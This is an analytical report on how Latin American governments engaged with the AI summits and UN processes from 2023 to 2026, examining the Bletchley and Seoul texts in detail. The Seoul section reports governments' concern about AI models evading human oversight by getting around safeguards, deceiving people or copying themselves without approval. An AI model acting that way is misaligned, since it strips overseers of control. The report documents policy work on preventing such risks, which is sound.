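# Latin American governments at the AI summits and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

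## The summits, the UN process and how to read a government's position

Since 2023, governments have negotiated over artificial intelligence (AI) mainly at the United Nations and at a series of AI summits, each hosted by a different country. Latin American governments take part in both, though unevenly. Brazil and Chile were the only countries from the region to sign the declaration of the first summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All the region's governments have a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly. Two smaller groups have also issued texts on AI, the G20 (a forum of large economies) and BRICS (a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025.

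Neither the summit texts nor the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are binding. They are useful mainly as evidence of what a government was willing to endorse, and that evidence is harder to interpret than a list of signatures suggests.

### How the summits work

A summit's host chooses the theme, sends the invitations and leads the drafting of the declaration. Governments that agree with the text endorse it by letting the host list them under it. Officials and reporters also call this signing, but it creates no legal duty.

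Each summit's host decides whom to invite, so the guest lists have varied a great deal. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Britain capped Bletchley at 100 individuals from 30 countries with relatively advanced AI capabilities, and there were 29 signatories. France admitted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to its Paris summit of February 2025, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed. CSIS counts only 11 signatories for the Seoul summit of May 2024, but that figure covers just the leaders' declaration. Ministers in Seoul issued a second statement with a longer list of signatories, and Chile and Mexico appear only on that list.

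The summits' theme has also changed. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", and Seoul added innovation and inclusion to safety. Paris was an "AI Action Summit", by which the French government largely meant investment and adoption, and CSIS judged that safety had all but vanished from the official documents. Days later the British AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, changed its name to the AI Security Institute. India called its February 2026 summit the "AI Impact Summit". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes a voluntary text with 91 endorsements and seven pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The total number of endorsements includes both countries and international organisations, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier totals.

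A government that signed in 2023 agreed to rather different things from one that signed in 2026, though both joined the same series of meetings.

### How the UN differs

All 193 UN member states can take part in the General Assembly without an invitation, and each has one vote. Drafts usually start in one of the Assembly's committees and then go to the full Assembly. Economic questions, for instance, go to the Second Committee. At the 79th session, its rapporteur, Stefany Veiga Romero of Uruguay, brought the Assembly 39 draft resolutions and two draft decisions, according to a United Nations meeting record. Approval in committee is thus a strong sign of what the Assembly will do, but the full Assembly must still adopt the draft.

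Many texts pass by consensus, without a vote. The Assembly adopted the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on digital policy, by consensus in December 2025. When a text passes this way, a state can stay silent, state reservations, or dissociate itself, which means formally stating that it does not join all or part of the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Argentina's delegate in the Second Committee's 80th session dissociated the country from every paragraph out of line with its foreign policy and promised a list later. Without that list, the statement gives almost no information about Argentina's position on AI.

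Developing countries often negotiate through the G77 and China, their main group at the UN. A member's view may then reach the record only inside a group statement. (Mexico left the group in 1994 and speaks for itself.)

The UN appeals to these countries largely because they are absent from other AI governance efforts. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats this count. The UN responded with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum where all 193 states sat with companies, researchers and civil society. Diplomats call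 a process multilateral when states make the decisions, and multistakeholder when companies, researchers and civil society share in them.

The Security Council is the exception because it does not give every state a seat. It has 15 members, and Latin America and the Caribbean always hold two of the elected seats. Brazil and Ecuador held them when the Council first debated AI in July 2023, and Colombia and Panama hold them in 2026. Other states can speak at the Council's open debates, but at many briefings they only listen.

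### The governments

Nine governments recur in this history, and four of them have changed political direction since Bletchley.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has been president of Brazil, the region's largest economy, since January 2023. He won another term on 25 October 2026 with 51.78% of valid votes, according to MercoPress' *Lula wins Brazil's presidency for a fourth time* (2026). His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, refused to concede and asked for an annulment, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). But the electoral court has declared Lula the winner, so it is reasonable to expect continuity in foreign policy.

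Chile endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under the left-wing Gabriel Boric; the right-wing José Antonio Kast succeeded him in March 2026. In Argentina, the libertarian Javier Milei succeeded the Peronist Alberto Fernández in December 2023, about five weeks after Bletchley. In Colombia, a member of the Security Council for 2026 and 2027, Abelardo de la Espriella succeeded Gustavo Petro, the country's first left-wing president in modern times, on 7 August 2026. Xinhua's *De la Espriella sworn in as Colombia's new president* (2026) notes that Milei and Kast attended the inauguration, and Khaleej Times' *Colombia's new president vows to 'defeat narco-terrorists'* (2026), an AFP report, describes the new president as keen on closer ties with Washington. Uruguay, which hosted a regional ministerial meeting on AI ethics in October 2024, moved left in March 2025, when the centre-left Yamandú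 Orsi succeeded the centre-right Luis Lacalle Pou.

The remaining four countries show more continuity. Mexico endorsed the Seoul statement under Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and Claudia Sheinbaum, from the same party, succeeded him in October 2024. The region's governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 to call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Rodrigo Chaves was president then, and his ally Laura Fernández succeeded him in May 2026. Nayib Bukele has governed El Salvador since 2019, and the country's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, was one of the two co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. Paraguay, under Santiago Peña since August 2023, voted against a Russian draft on AI governance in November 2026.

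MercoPress counts Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Bolivia among Brazil's neighbours that have mostly aligned themselves with Donald Trump's administration, but that alone is not enough to infer their AI diplomacy. Tanner and colleagues report that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's ambassador was co-chairing the UN dialogue in Geneva.

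Dates also matter because governments change. Argentina's absence from the Bletchley list cannot be Milei's policy, since he was not yet in office. Chile signed the declaration under Boric. Because it is non-binding, Kast has nothing to withdraw from, so his silence about it would be weak evidence of either support or opposition.

### Frontier AI and the language of severe risk

In the Bletchley Declaration, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that fit this definition change, and those of 2023 are well behind the ones governments discussed in 2026.

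Frontier-safety language refers to severe or catastrophic harm from these models, or calls for testing and thresholds to prevent it. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The harm may come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intent or evades human oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used this language at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, when he told members that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks and called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls that meeting the Council's first to focus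 specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

General wording about safety does not count as frontier-safety language. According to CADE, the New Delhi declaration calls for "robust and secure" AI systems, but a government could accept those words with only software reliability in mind. Discrimination, job losses and unequal access are serious subjects, but a text about them counts only if it also names severe harm from the most capable models.

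Autonomous weapons also need separate treatment. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may run on quite simple software, and the objection is to delegating force to a machine. States discuss these weapons largely separately, in Geneva, where a push by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding instrument fell short in November 2026, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports. A government can take one of the world's firmest positions on these weapons and have nothing on record about frontier models.

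### Judging acceptance

Four markers help in judging how far a government has accepted frontier-safety language:

1. The government endorsed the text, or voted for it.
2. The text names severe harm or loss of control.
3. The government used such language in a speech of its own.
4. The government later acted on it, for example by setting up an AI safety institute or requiring tests of advanced models.

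A government's signature on a declaration is little evidence of its position on a harm unless the text names that harm. A government that signs a declaration about access to computing power has accepted something else. Even when the text names the harm, a signature is only modest evidence, because a declaration covers many subjects and a government may sign for the sake of one paragraph. Silence during adoption by consensus is weaker still. A speech is better evidence, because the delegation chooses its own words and has only a few minutes to speak. Action is the strongest evidence of the four, but inaction is ambiguous because a government may lack money, specialists or votes. Lula, for instance, will face a Congress in which Bolsonaro's Liberal Party has the largest bloc in both chambers.

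Failure to meet the markers is not the same as resistance, and three different situations tend to get lumped together under that name.

A government may be missing from a list of signatories because it had no invitation, sent nobody with authority to sign, failed to get clearance from its capital in time, or disagreed with the text. At the Paris summit, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the text did too little on global governance and on harder questions of national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its stress on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. We know that their motives differed only because people in the two governments explained them.

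Another is changing the subject, as when a meeting takes up severe risk and a government talks about inequality. The subject that most often replaces safety is capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to build, use and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government can rank safety second or third without rejecting it. It also matters who changed the subject. At a summit, the host does so and the signatories follow. When Brazil chaired the G20 and BRICS, it had more say over what the texts left out, and so more responsibility for it.

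The third is open objection, which requires a statement or a vote. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance". Votes need more careful interpretation. The Russian draft of November 2026 passed the Second Committee by 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given its scientific panel and the dialogue. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying the Russian agency TASS, adds that Brazil voted yes, that Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft and that the full Assembly was to decide in December. Because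 the dispute was over the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, Paraguay's no and Brazil's yes are good evidence of their positions on that role but little evidence of their views on frontier risk.

### Dates, July 2023 to November 2026

- 18 July 2023: The UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 22 December 2023: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
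- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea hosts the AI Seoul Summit.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts a resolution from China on AI capacity-building.
- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- 18–19 November 2024: G20 leaders meet in Rio de Janeiro.
- 19 December 2024: The Security Council holds a high-level briefing on AI.
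- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 6–7 July 2025: BRICS leaders meet in Rio de Janeiro.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.
- 24 September 2025: The Security Council holds an open debate on AI.
- 17 December 2025: The General Assembly adopts the review of the World Summit on the Information Society.
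- 18–19 February 2026: Governments endorse a declaration at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 6–7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its first session in Geneva.
- 23 September 2026: The Security Council holds a briefing on frontier AI risk.
- Mid-November 2026: States in Geneva fail to agree on negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.
- 18 November 2026: An informal Security Council expert group on technology, peace and security meets for the first time.
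- 24 November 2026: The Security Council debates technology and conflict resolution, and the Second Committee approves the Russian draft on AI governance.

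## Bletchley, November 2023: Brazil and Chile sign

On 1 November 2023, Brazil and Chile endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with 26 other countries and the European Union. No other Latin American government seems to have joined since. The UK government's page *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists one later addition, New Zealand, on 23 October 2024.

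The guest list probably explains most of the absences. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated the day before the summit, names Brazil as the only Latin American government. It also includes Argentina's National University of Córdoba among the academic attendees. Chile is missing from the list but signed the next day, so either it confirmed late or the British left it off by mistake. New Zealand was on the list but took almost a year to sign, perhaps only because it was between governments in November 2023.

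The list does not show whether Britain invited Argentina, Colombia, Mexico or the other Latin American countries. Britain probably did not, because there was room for so few people.

### The Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The Declaration has ten paragraphs, and the first three are about AI in general. The signatories begin with AI's potential for wellbeing, peace and prosperity. They then list areas where it is already used, such as housing, employment, education, health and justice, and say they want it to help with public services, food security, clean energy, biodiversity and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The third paragraph is about everyday harms and covers human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The signatories call all these issues "critically important" and say that addressing them is urgent.

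The fourth paragraph of the declaration covers frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models and some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The signatories see substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. They say these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and expect that frontier systems may also amplify disinformation. In the strongest sentence of the text, they then say there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

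That is clearly frontier-safety language, but it describes only what could happen. The signatories give no probability, and they call it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and the possible responses.

In the fifth paragraph, on cooperation, the signatories say that countries should consider proportionate regulation that favours innovation, and may classify risks according to their national circumstances and law. On frontier risks, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the Declaration, which gives each government considerable discretion.

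The sixth paragraph offers the most to a government mainly concerned with development. The signatories note the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to digital technology and people without it. They also welcome policies that help developing countries build capacity and close the development gap, but "welcome" is a weak verb that doesn't commit any signatory to pay for anything.

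The signatories say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and should meet it through testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Brazil and Chile could easily accept this part of the declaration, since none of the companies on the British guest list was Latin American.

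The last three paragraphs set out a two-part agenda for frontier AI: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing national policies to deal with them, which may differ by country. Those policies include tools for safety testing and more capability in the public sector. The signatories also back an international research network on frontier AI safety and promise an "inclusive global dialogue" and another meeting in 2024.

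A minister in Brasília or Santiago could therefore draw almost entirely on the Declaration's second, third and sixth paragraphs and present it at home as a text about health, schools, food, rights, bias and the digital divide. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), instead leads with frontier AI and quotes the sentence on catastrophic harm. It has one sentence on bias and privacy and nothing on the digital divide. It names Brazil near the top as one of nine endorsers, while Chile appears only in the full list at the end. Either account would be accurate but incomplete. The British one is closer to the Declaration's purpose, because the Declaration's agenda covers only frontier risk.

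### What the two governments said

How Brazil and Chile did present it is harder to establish. No delegate names or ministry communiqués about the summit have been found for either country, though both may well exist. Some smaller participants were easier to follow. On the day, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), which named deputy minister Georgiy Dubynskiy as the country's representative and quoted him on cybersecurity.

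The British records do not show what the Brazilian and Chilean delegates said. According to the programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the opening plenary gave the floor to "nations at the frontier of AI development", a description that fits neither country. The delegates then split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries from that day. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired three of the tables, and no chair came from a Latin American government. The summaries do not attribute points to countries, so any contribution by Brazil or Chile cannot be identified.

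The roundtable summaries show what the Brazilian and Chilean delegations heard. Participants at the table on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially evade human control. They had too little evidence to rule it out, however, and the summary mentions a possible pause in some frontier development. Participants at the table on AI in society instead spoke of an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Elsewhere, participants asked for action on the digital divide, collaborations to narrow global inequalities, and more geographical and linguistic inclusion in research. On the second day, ministers discussed elections, skills and the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the companion volume of *AI Safety Summit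 2023* (UK government, 2023).

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the host's account of both days, records that participants had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Some pointed out that developing countries may have little access to the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical enablers of AI safety, which makes capacity-building part of the safety agenda. It is unclear from the summary whether Brazil or Chile made any of these arguments, which could also have come from countries such as India, Kenya or Nigeria.

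The Chair's summary lists "the recently agreed Santiago Declaration" among the other initiatives that participants mentioned. Chile had hosted the meeting that produced it about a week before the summit, so a Chilean or Brazilian delegate is the most likely person to have brought it up.

The Santiago text is also the best evidence of what the two governments wanted from AI diplomacy at the time. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed it and that Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations. The signatories included Brazil and seven countries that did not sign at Bletchley: Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay and Uruguay. In the *Declaración de Santiago*, these governments start from the UN Charter, international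 human rights law and the work of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They also set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The declaration's full title refers to "ethical" AI, while the British summit's title referred to safety.

Etcheverry said that the main aim was a common regional voice on AI, and that she hoped Chile could represent Latin America in the global conversation, in remarks published in October 2023 by La Región Hoy, a Chilean news site. Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026* (2024) reports that when she presented the country's new AI policy in May 2024, she said Chile had decided "to be a protagonist" in this wave of technology. That ambition gave Chile a reason to go to Bletchley regardless of its views on frontier risk.

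In a 2025 submission to the UN's disarmament office, Chile described its part in the British, Korean and French summits as a reflection of its work for ethical and responsible AI. In the same paragraph, it noted that it was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment of readiness for AI. It did not mention misuse or loss of control there, so the passage gives the impression that Bletchley was a meeting on AI ethics.

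For Brazil there is no comparable statement about Bletchley, and its reasons for signing are a matter of inference.

### What the signatures were worth

On one reading, Brazil and Chile accepted catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a shared concern. The text supports this directly. Diplomats are unlikely to have overlooked the fourth paragraph, because the summit had "AI Safety" in its name and a British paper on frontier risks was circulating a week beforehand. According to the Chair's summary, all the countries present also welcomed the plan for a scientific report on frontier AI. A Brazilian researcher later sat on the report's advisory committee, according to Agência FAPESP, the news service of a São Paulo research foundation.

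The Chair's summary goes further, stating that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It is not reliable evidence of Brazil's or Chile's views, because it is the host's description of a gathering of about 150 people.

On the other reading, Brazil and Chile gave up little by signing. The Declaration is not binding, its firmest demands fall on companies in other countries, and it has a paragraph for almost every priority. The United States and China both signed, so Brazil and Chile did not have to take sides. The setting was also informal. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a Brazilian research organisation, notes that neither the Bletchley nor the Paris summit had an established institution behind it and compares such meetings to a "diplomatic fair".

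The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), from the second day of the summit, sets out a plan to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments that backed it took on more than they had under the Declaration, including plans to invest in their own capacity for testing. Ten countries and the EU did so, none of them Latin American. Brazil and Chile's absence should not be held against them, since the plan was mainly for governments with frontier developers on their territory, and China and India were missing as well. But the drop from 28 countries to ten suggests that so many signed the Declaration partly because it required little of them.

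Still, a government that thought talk of catastrophe a harmful distraction could have declined to sign without much trouble, as New Zealand's year of delay suggests. Brazil and Chile therefore seem to have been willing to state publicly, alongside other governments, that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm and that countries should study the danger together. Nothing available shows that either government ranked that danger above inequality or access, or used such language in its own name at the summit. Chile later joined the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds in May 2024, but Brazil is not listed under it.

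### Objections to the guest list and the focus

No Latin American criticism from the time of the summit was found. A later Brazilian critique, on the legal news site Migalhas, addresses an international text on AI safety, probably the Bletchley Declaration. Its author objects that the text deals almost entirely with extreme risks such as loss of control and neglects real and present ones, that its language is vague and its principles voluntary, and that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon had a disproportionate role in the process. The author sees possible corporate capture of decision-making.

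If the first objection is aimed at Bletchley, it is too strong a description of the declaration's wording, which includes a paragraph on everyday harms and another on development. It describes the agenda much more fairly, since the agenda omits both subjects.

Attendance figures give the complaint about companies some support. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), the guest list had 40 industry and related organisations, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. The same list had one Latin American government and one Latin American university. However, attending did not necessarily mean influencing the text, and only governments endorsed the Declaration.

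Some participants were also uneasy about the guest list. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, asked for more voices from the Global South and warned that generative AI would probably widen global divides, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports.

The hosts defended the summit's makeup, though not in response to Latin American critics in particular. Before the summit Matt Clifford, one of its organisers, said the number of guests was capped because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Afterwards the technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament that the signatories represented "a majority of the world's population and economy" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). China and India account for much of that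 majority. Scully's point is a reasonable defence of the summit's weight, but it does little to address the representation of a region where only two of 33 states signed.

Britain replied to criticism of the summit's subject by saying that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on existing harms. The Chair's summary adds that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. During the summit, Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI and development, to fund work with innovators and institutions across Africa. The British accounts of the summit mention no equivalent funding for Latin America.

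## Seoul, May 2024: Chile and Mexico sign, Brazil is not listed

Six months after Bletchley, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the smaller AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video link on the first day, ministers met in Seoul on the second, and each group issued its own text. No Latin American government signed the leaders' text, but Chile and Mexico signed the ministers' statement, which goes into far more detail about severe risks. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, is listed on neither and seems to have given no public reason.

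### Two sessions and two lists

The leaders had only an hour and a half to meet, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that the organisers had invited the leaders of the G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies), Singapore and Australia. Those nine countries, co-host South Korea and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration. Latin American countries are probably missing from it because their leaders were not invited. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* instead describes the session as bringing together the same governments as Bletchley, but the list of ten countries fits Nam's account better.

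*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is mostly about cooperation. In it, the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", support the creation of AI safety institutes and recognise that companies developing frontier AI have a particular responsibility. An annex sets out plans for an international network to speed up research on AI safety. Neither document mentions catastrophic harm, biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

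South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the ministers' meeting on the afternoon of 22 May. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland were on the original Bletchley list but not on this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. It was Mexico's first signature at one of these summits.

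### What the ministers accepted about severe risk

Four paragraphs of the Ministerial Statement contain most of the frontier-safety language.

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognise three roles for governments: setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, promoting "credible external evaluations" (tests by people outside the developer) of models that could pose severe risks, and working with companies, researchers, civil society and other countries to identify thresholds of severe risk.

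The sentence on external evaluations applies only to models developed in a signatory's own jurisdiction, so it required little of Chile or Mexico, which had no frontier developers. The sentence on frameworks also covers the deployment and use of models, so it is relevant to both countries, where people use models from abroad. On paper, Chile and Mexico accepted that they have a part in governing frontier AI even though they do not build it. That goes further than the Bletchley text, which placed its firmest demands on developers.

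The ministers describe a threshold as the point at which the risks of a model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would therefore be over the threshold even if its developer had added filters that reliably blocked such requests. The ministers do count safeguards among the criteria for assessing risk, along with a model's capabilities, propensities, foreseeable misuse, deployment setting and reach. But they give no numbers, and they do not say what a government should do when a model crosses a threshold.

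The first kind of severe risk, in paragraph 1.3, is that a frontier model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The ministers connect this risk to existing law, including the two conventions that ban such weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. They also stress the importance of multilateral discussion. A foreign ministry with experience of disarmament would find most of this familiar.

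Paragraph 1.4 is about loss of control. The ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model could do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying or modifying itself) without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" extends the concern from what a model can do to what it tends to do. The ministers want more empirical data about highly agentic models, which can carry out long tasks on their own, but they also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing" misuse and misalignment, and they do not make prevention conditional on that data.

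Finally, in paragraph W3 the signatories plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

The two examples of risks that 27 governments agreed on in Seoul are more specific than the Bletchley wording of six months earlier, which referred to biotechnology and to unintended issues of control without saying what either might involve. Nam reported that Bletchley did not identify the risks in detail because the discussions were at an early stage and governments had different views. A tester could use the Seoul wording to start designing an experiment, for example to see whether a model copies itself to another server.

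However, the Seoul text is stronger only in some ways. The ministers call risks "severe" but never catastrophic, and their examples omit cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was one of the two main concerns at Bletchley. They also word their claims cautiously, writing that severe risks "could be posed" and that assessment "may involve" measuring capabilities. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* complained that the statement "lacked specificity". That complaint is fair from anyone who wants limits that a regulator could apply, but less fair as a comparison with the previous summit.

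The same article's headline overstated the agreement by describing the 27 governments as setting "red lines". Sixteen AI companies had signed voluntary commitments the day before, including a promise not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe. Chile and Mexico had agreed to help with that work, but not to stop anyone from developing or deploying systems that pose severe risks.

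### The parts on innovation and inclusivity

The Ministerial Statement also has sections on innovation and inclusivity, which together are about as long as the one on safety. In the innovation section, the ministers favour using AI in public services such as welfare, education and healthcare, and in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They want small firms, start-ups and universities to have easier access to AI resources. They also ask developers to consider their energy use and encourage low-power chips, an industry South Korea had an interest in promoting.

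The inclusivity section is closer to what Latin American governments usually ask for. The ministers recognise that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably". They promise to promote AI education, including through capacity-building, and to help bridge divides between and within countries. They see a need for more joint research and training with developing countries and want cultural and linguistic diversity at every stage of AI design and use. They encourage developing countries to take part in discussions on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals.

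In the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers call themselves "committed" four times, all in these two sections. On safety, they use the verbs "recognise", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". For a government that cared mainly about access to AI, the wording was somewhat firmer than at Bletchley, where the signatories had only welcomed such help, but it still included no money or deadline. Chile or Mexico quite possibly signed mostly for these two sections.

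The organisation of the summit was less inclusive than the text. The leaders' session was titled "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". The ministers note that the three priorities came up on the first day, but no Latin American government appears to have been in that day's meeting. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers' programme had one session on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered energy, jobs, disinformation and bias. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reports that questions remained afterwards about who was included and which risks came first.

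### Attending and endorsing

China is the clearest example of a government attending a summit without endorsing its text. It had signed at Bletchley, and it sent government officials to the ministers' meeting in Seoul, where, according to the British press release, they took part in the discussions on safety. Yet MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China was "not part of the agreements", and neither source gives a reason.

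Conversely, the Netherlands joined the statement but probably did not attend the summit. Three weeks before the summit, the Dutch government told Reuters that it would not attend, and the country is missing from the list of participants, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (UK government, 2024).

Chile and Mexico are missing from that list too. It names 20 governments, none of them Latin American, and leaves out eight of the 27 that endorsed the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, has a similar list of "main participants" that includes nobody from the region.

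Other accounts suggest otherwise. A photo caption in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) says that representatives of 28 countries and international organisations adopted the statement at the meeting. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) says that Australia took part in the summit with 27 other countries and the EU. That total of 28 countries would fit the 27 signatories plus China, but it could also be a miscount. Chile's 2025 submission to the UN's disarmament office also mentions the country's part in the Korean summit, but doesn't specify what it was.

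It is unclear whether a Chilean or Mexican minister attended, or whether the two governments sent an embassy official or approved the text from home. This matters little for judging what they accepted, because the statement names both countries and every published list of signatories agrees. It does make their influence harder to judge, because a government that only approved a finished text had less chance to shape it. No available source connects any phrase in the statement to Chile or Mexico.

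### Brazil's missing name

Brazil was invited. On 29 April 2024, about three weeks before the summit, Reuters reported that the Brazilian government was still considering the invitation (Coulter, 2024, *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout*, also carried by BusinessWorld). The government cited a clash with a G20 event it was hosting in the same week as the summit.

This is the only Brazilian explanation on record, and it concerns attendance. Brazil gave it before deciding whether to go, and probably before the ministers had a final text. It therefore does not explain why Brazil did not endorse the statement, especially as a country could apparently do so without travelling to Seoul. Plans also changed after Coulter's report. Canada had said that it would not attend, but it is listed as both a participant and a signatory.

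It is uncertain whether Brazil attended. Neither the British nor the Japanese list includes Brazil, but both also omit Chile and Mexico, so they are poor evidence that it was absent. According to the programme, the ministers' session would include representatives of 30 countries taking part in the international scientific report on AI safety. Brazil may have been one of them, since a Brazilian researcher sat on the report's advisory committee. Even if it was, the programme shows only whom the hosts expected.

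Brazil's own publications do not settle the matter. The foreign ministry's review of the first half of 2024, *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (Ministério das Relações Exteriores, 2024), has no entry for the Seoul summit in its contents list. But the review is a selection of documents, so the omission shows at most that the ministry did not treat Seoul as a highlight.

On 14 June, three weeks after Seoul, Lula called at the G7 summit in Italy for global and representative governance of AI so that everyone could share its benefits, and complained that existing institutions "perpetuate privileges", as Verdélio (2024) reported for Agência Brasil. The speech is weak evidence of why Brazil is not listed in the ministers' statement. A small, invitation-only summit fits poorly with Lula's view, but Brazil signed at Bletchley, which was also small and invitation-only, and Verdélio's report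 does not connect the speech with the statement.

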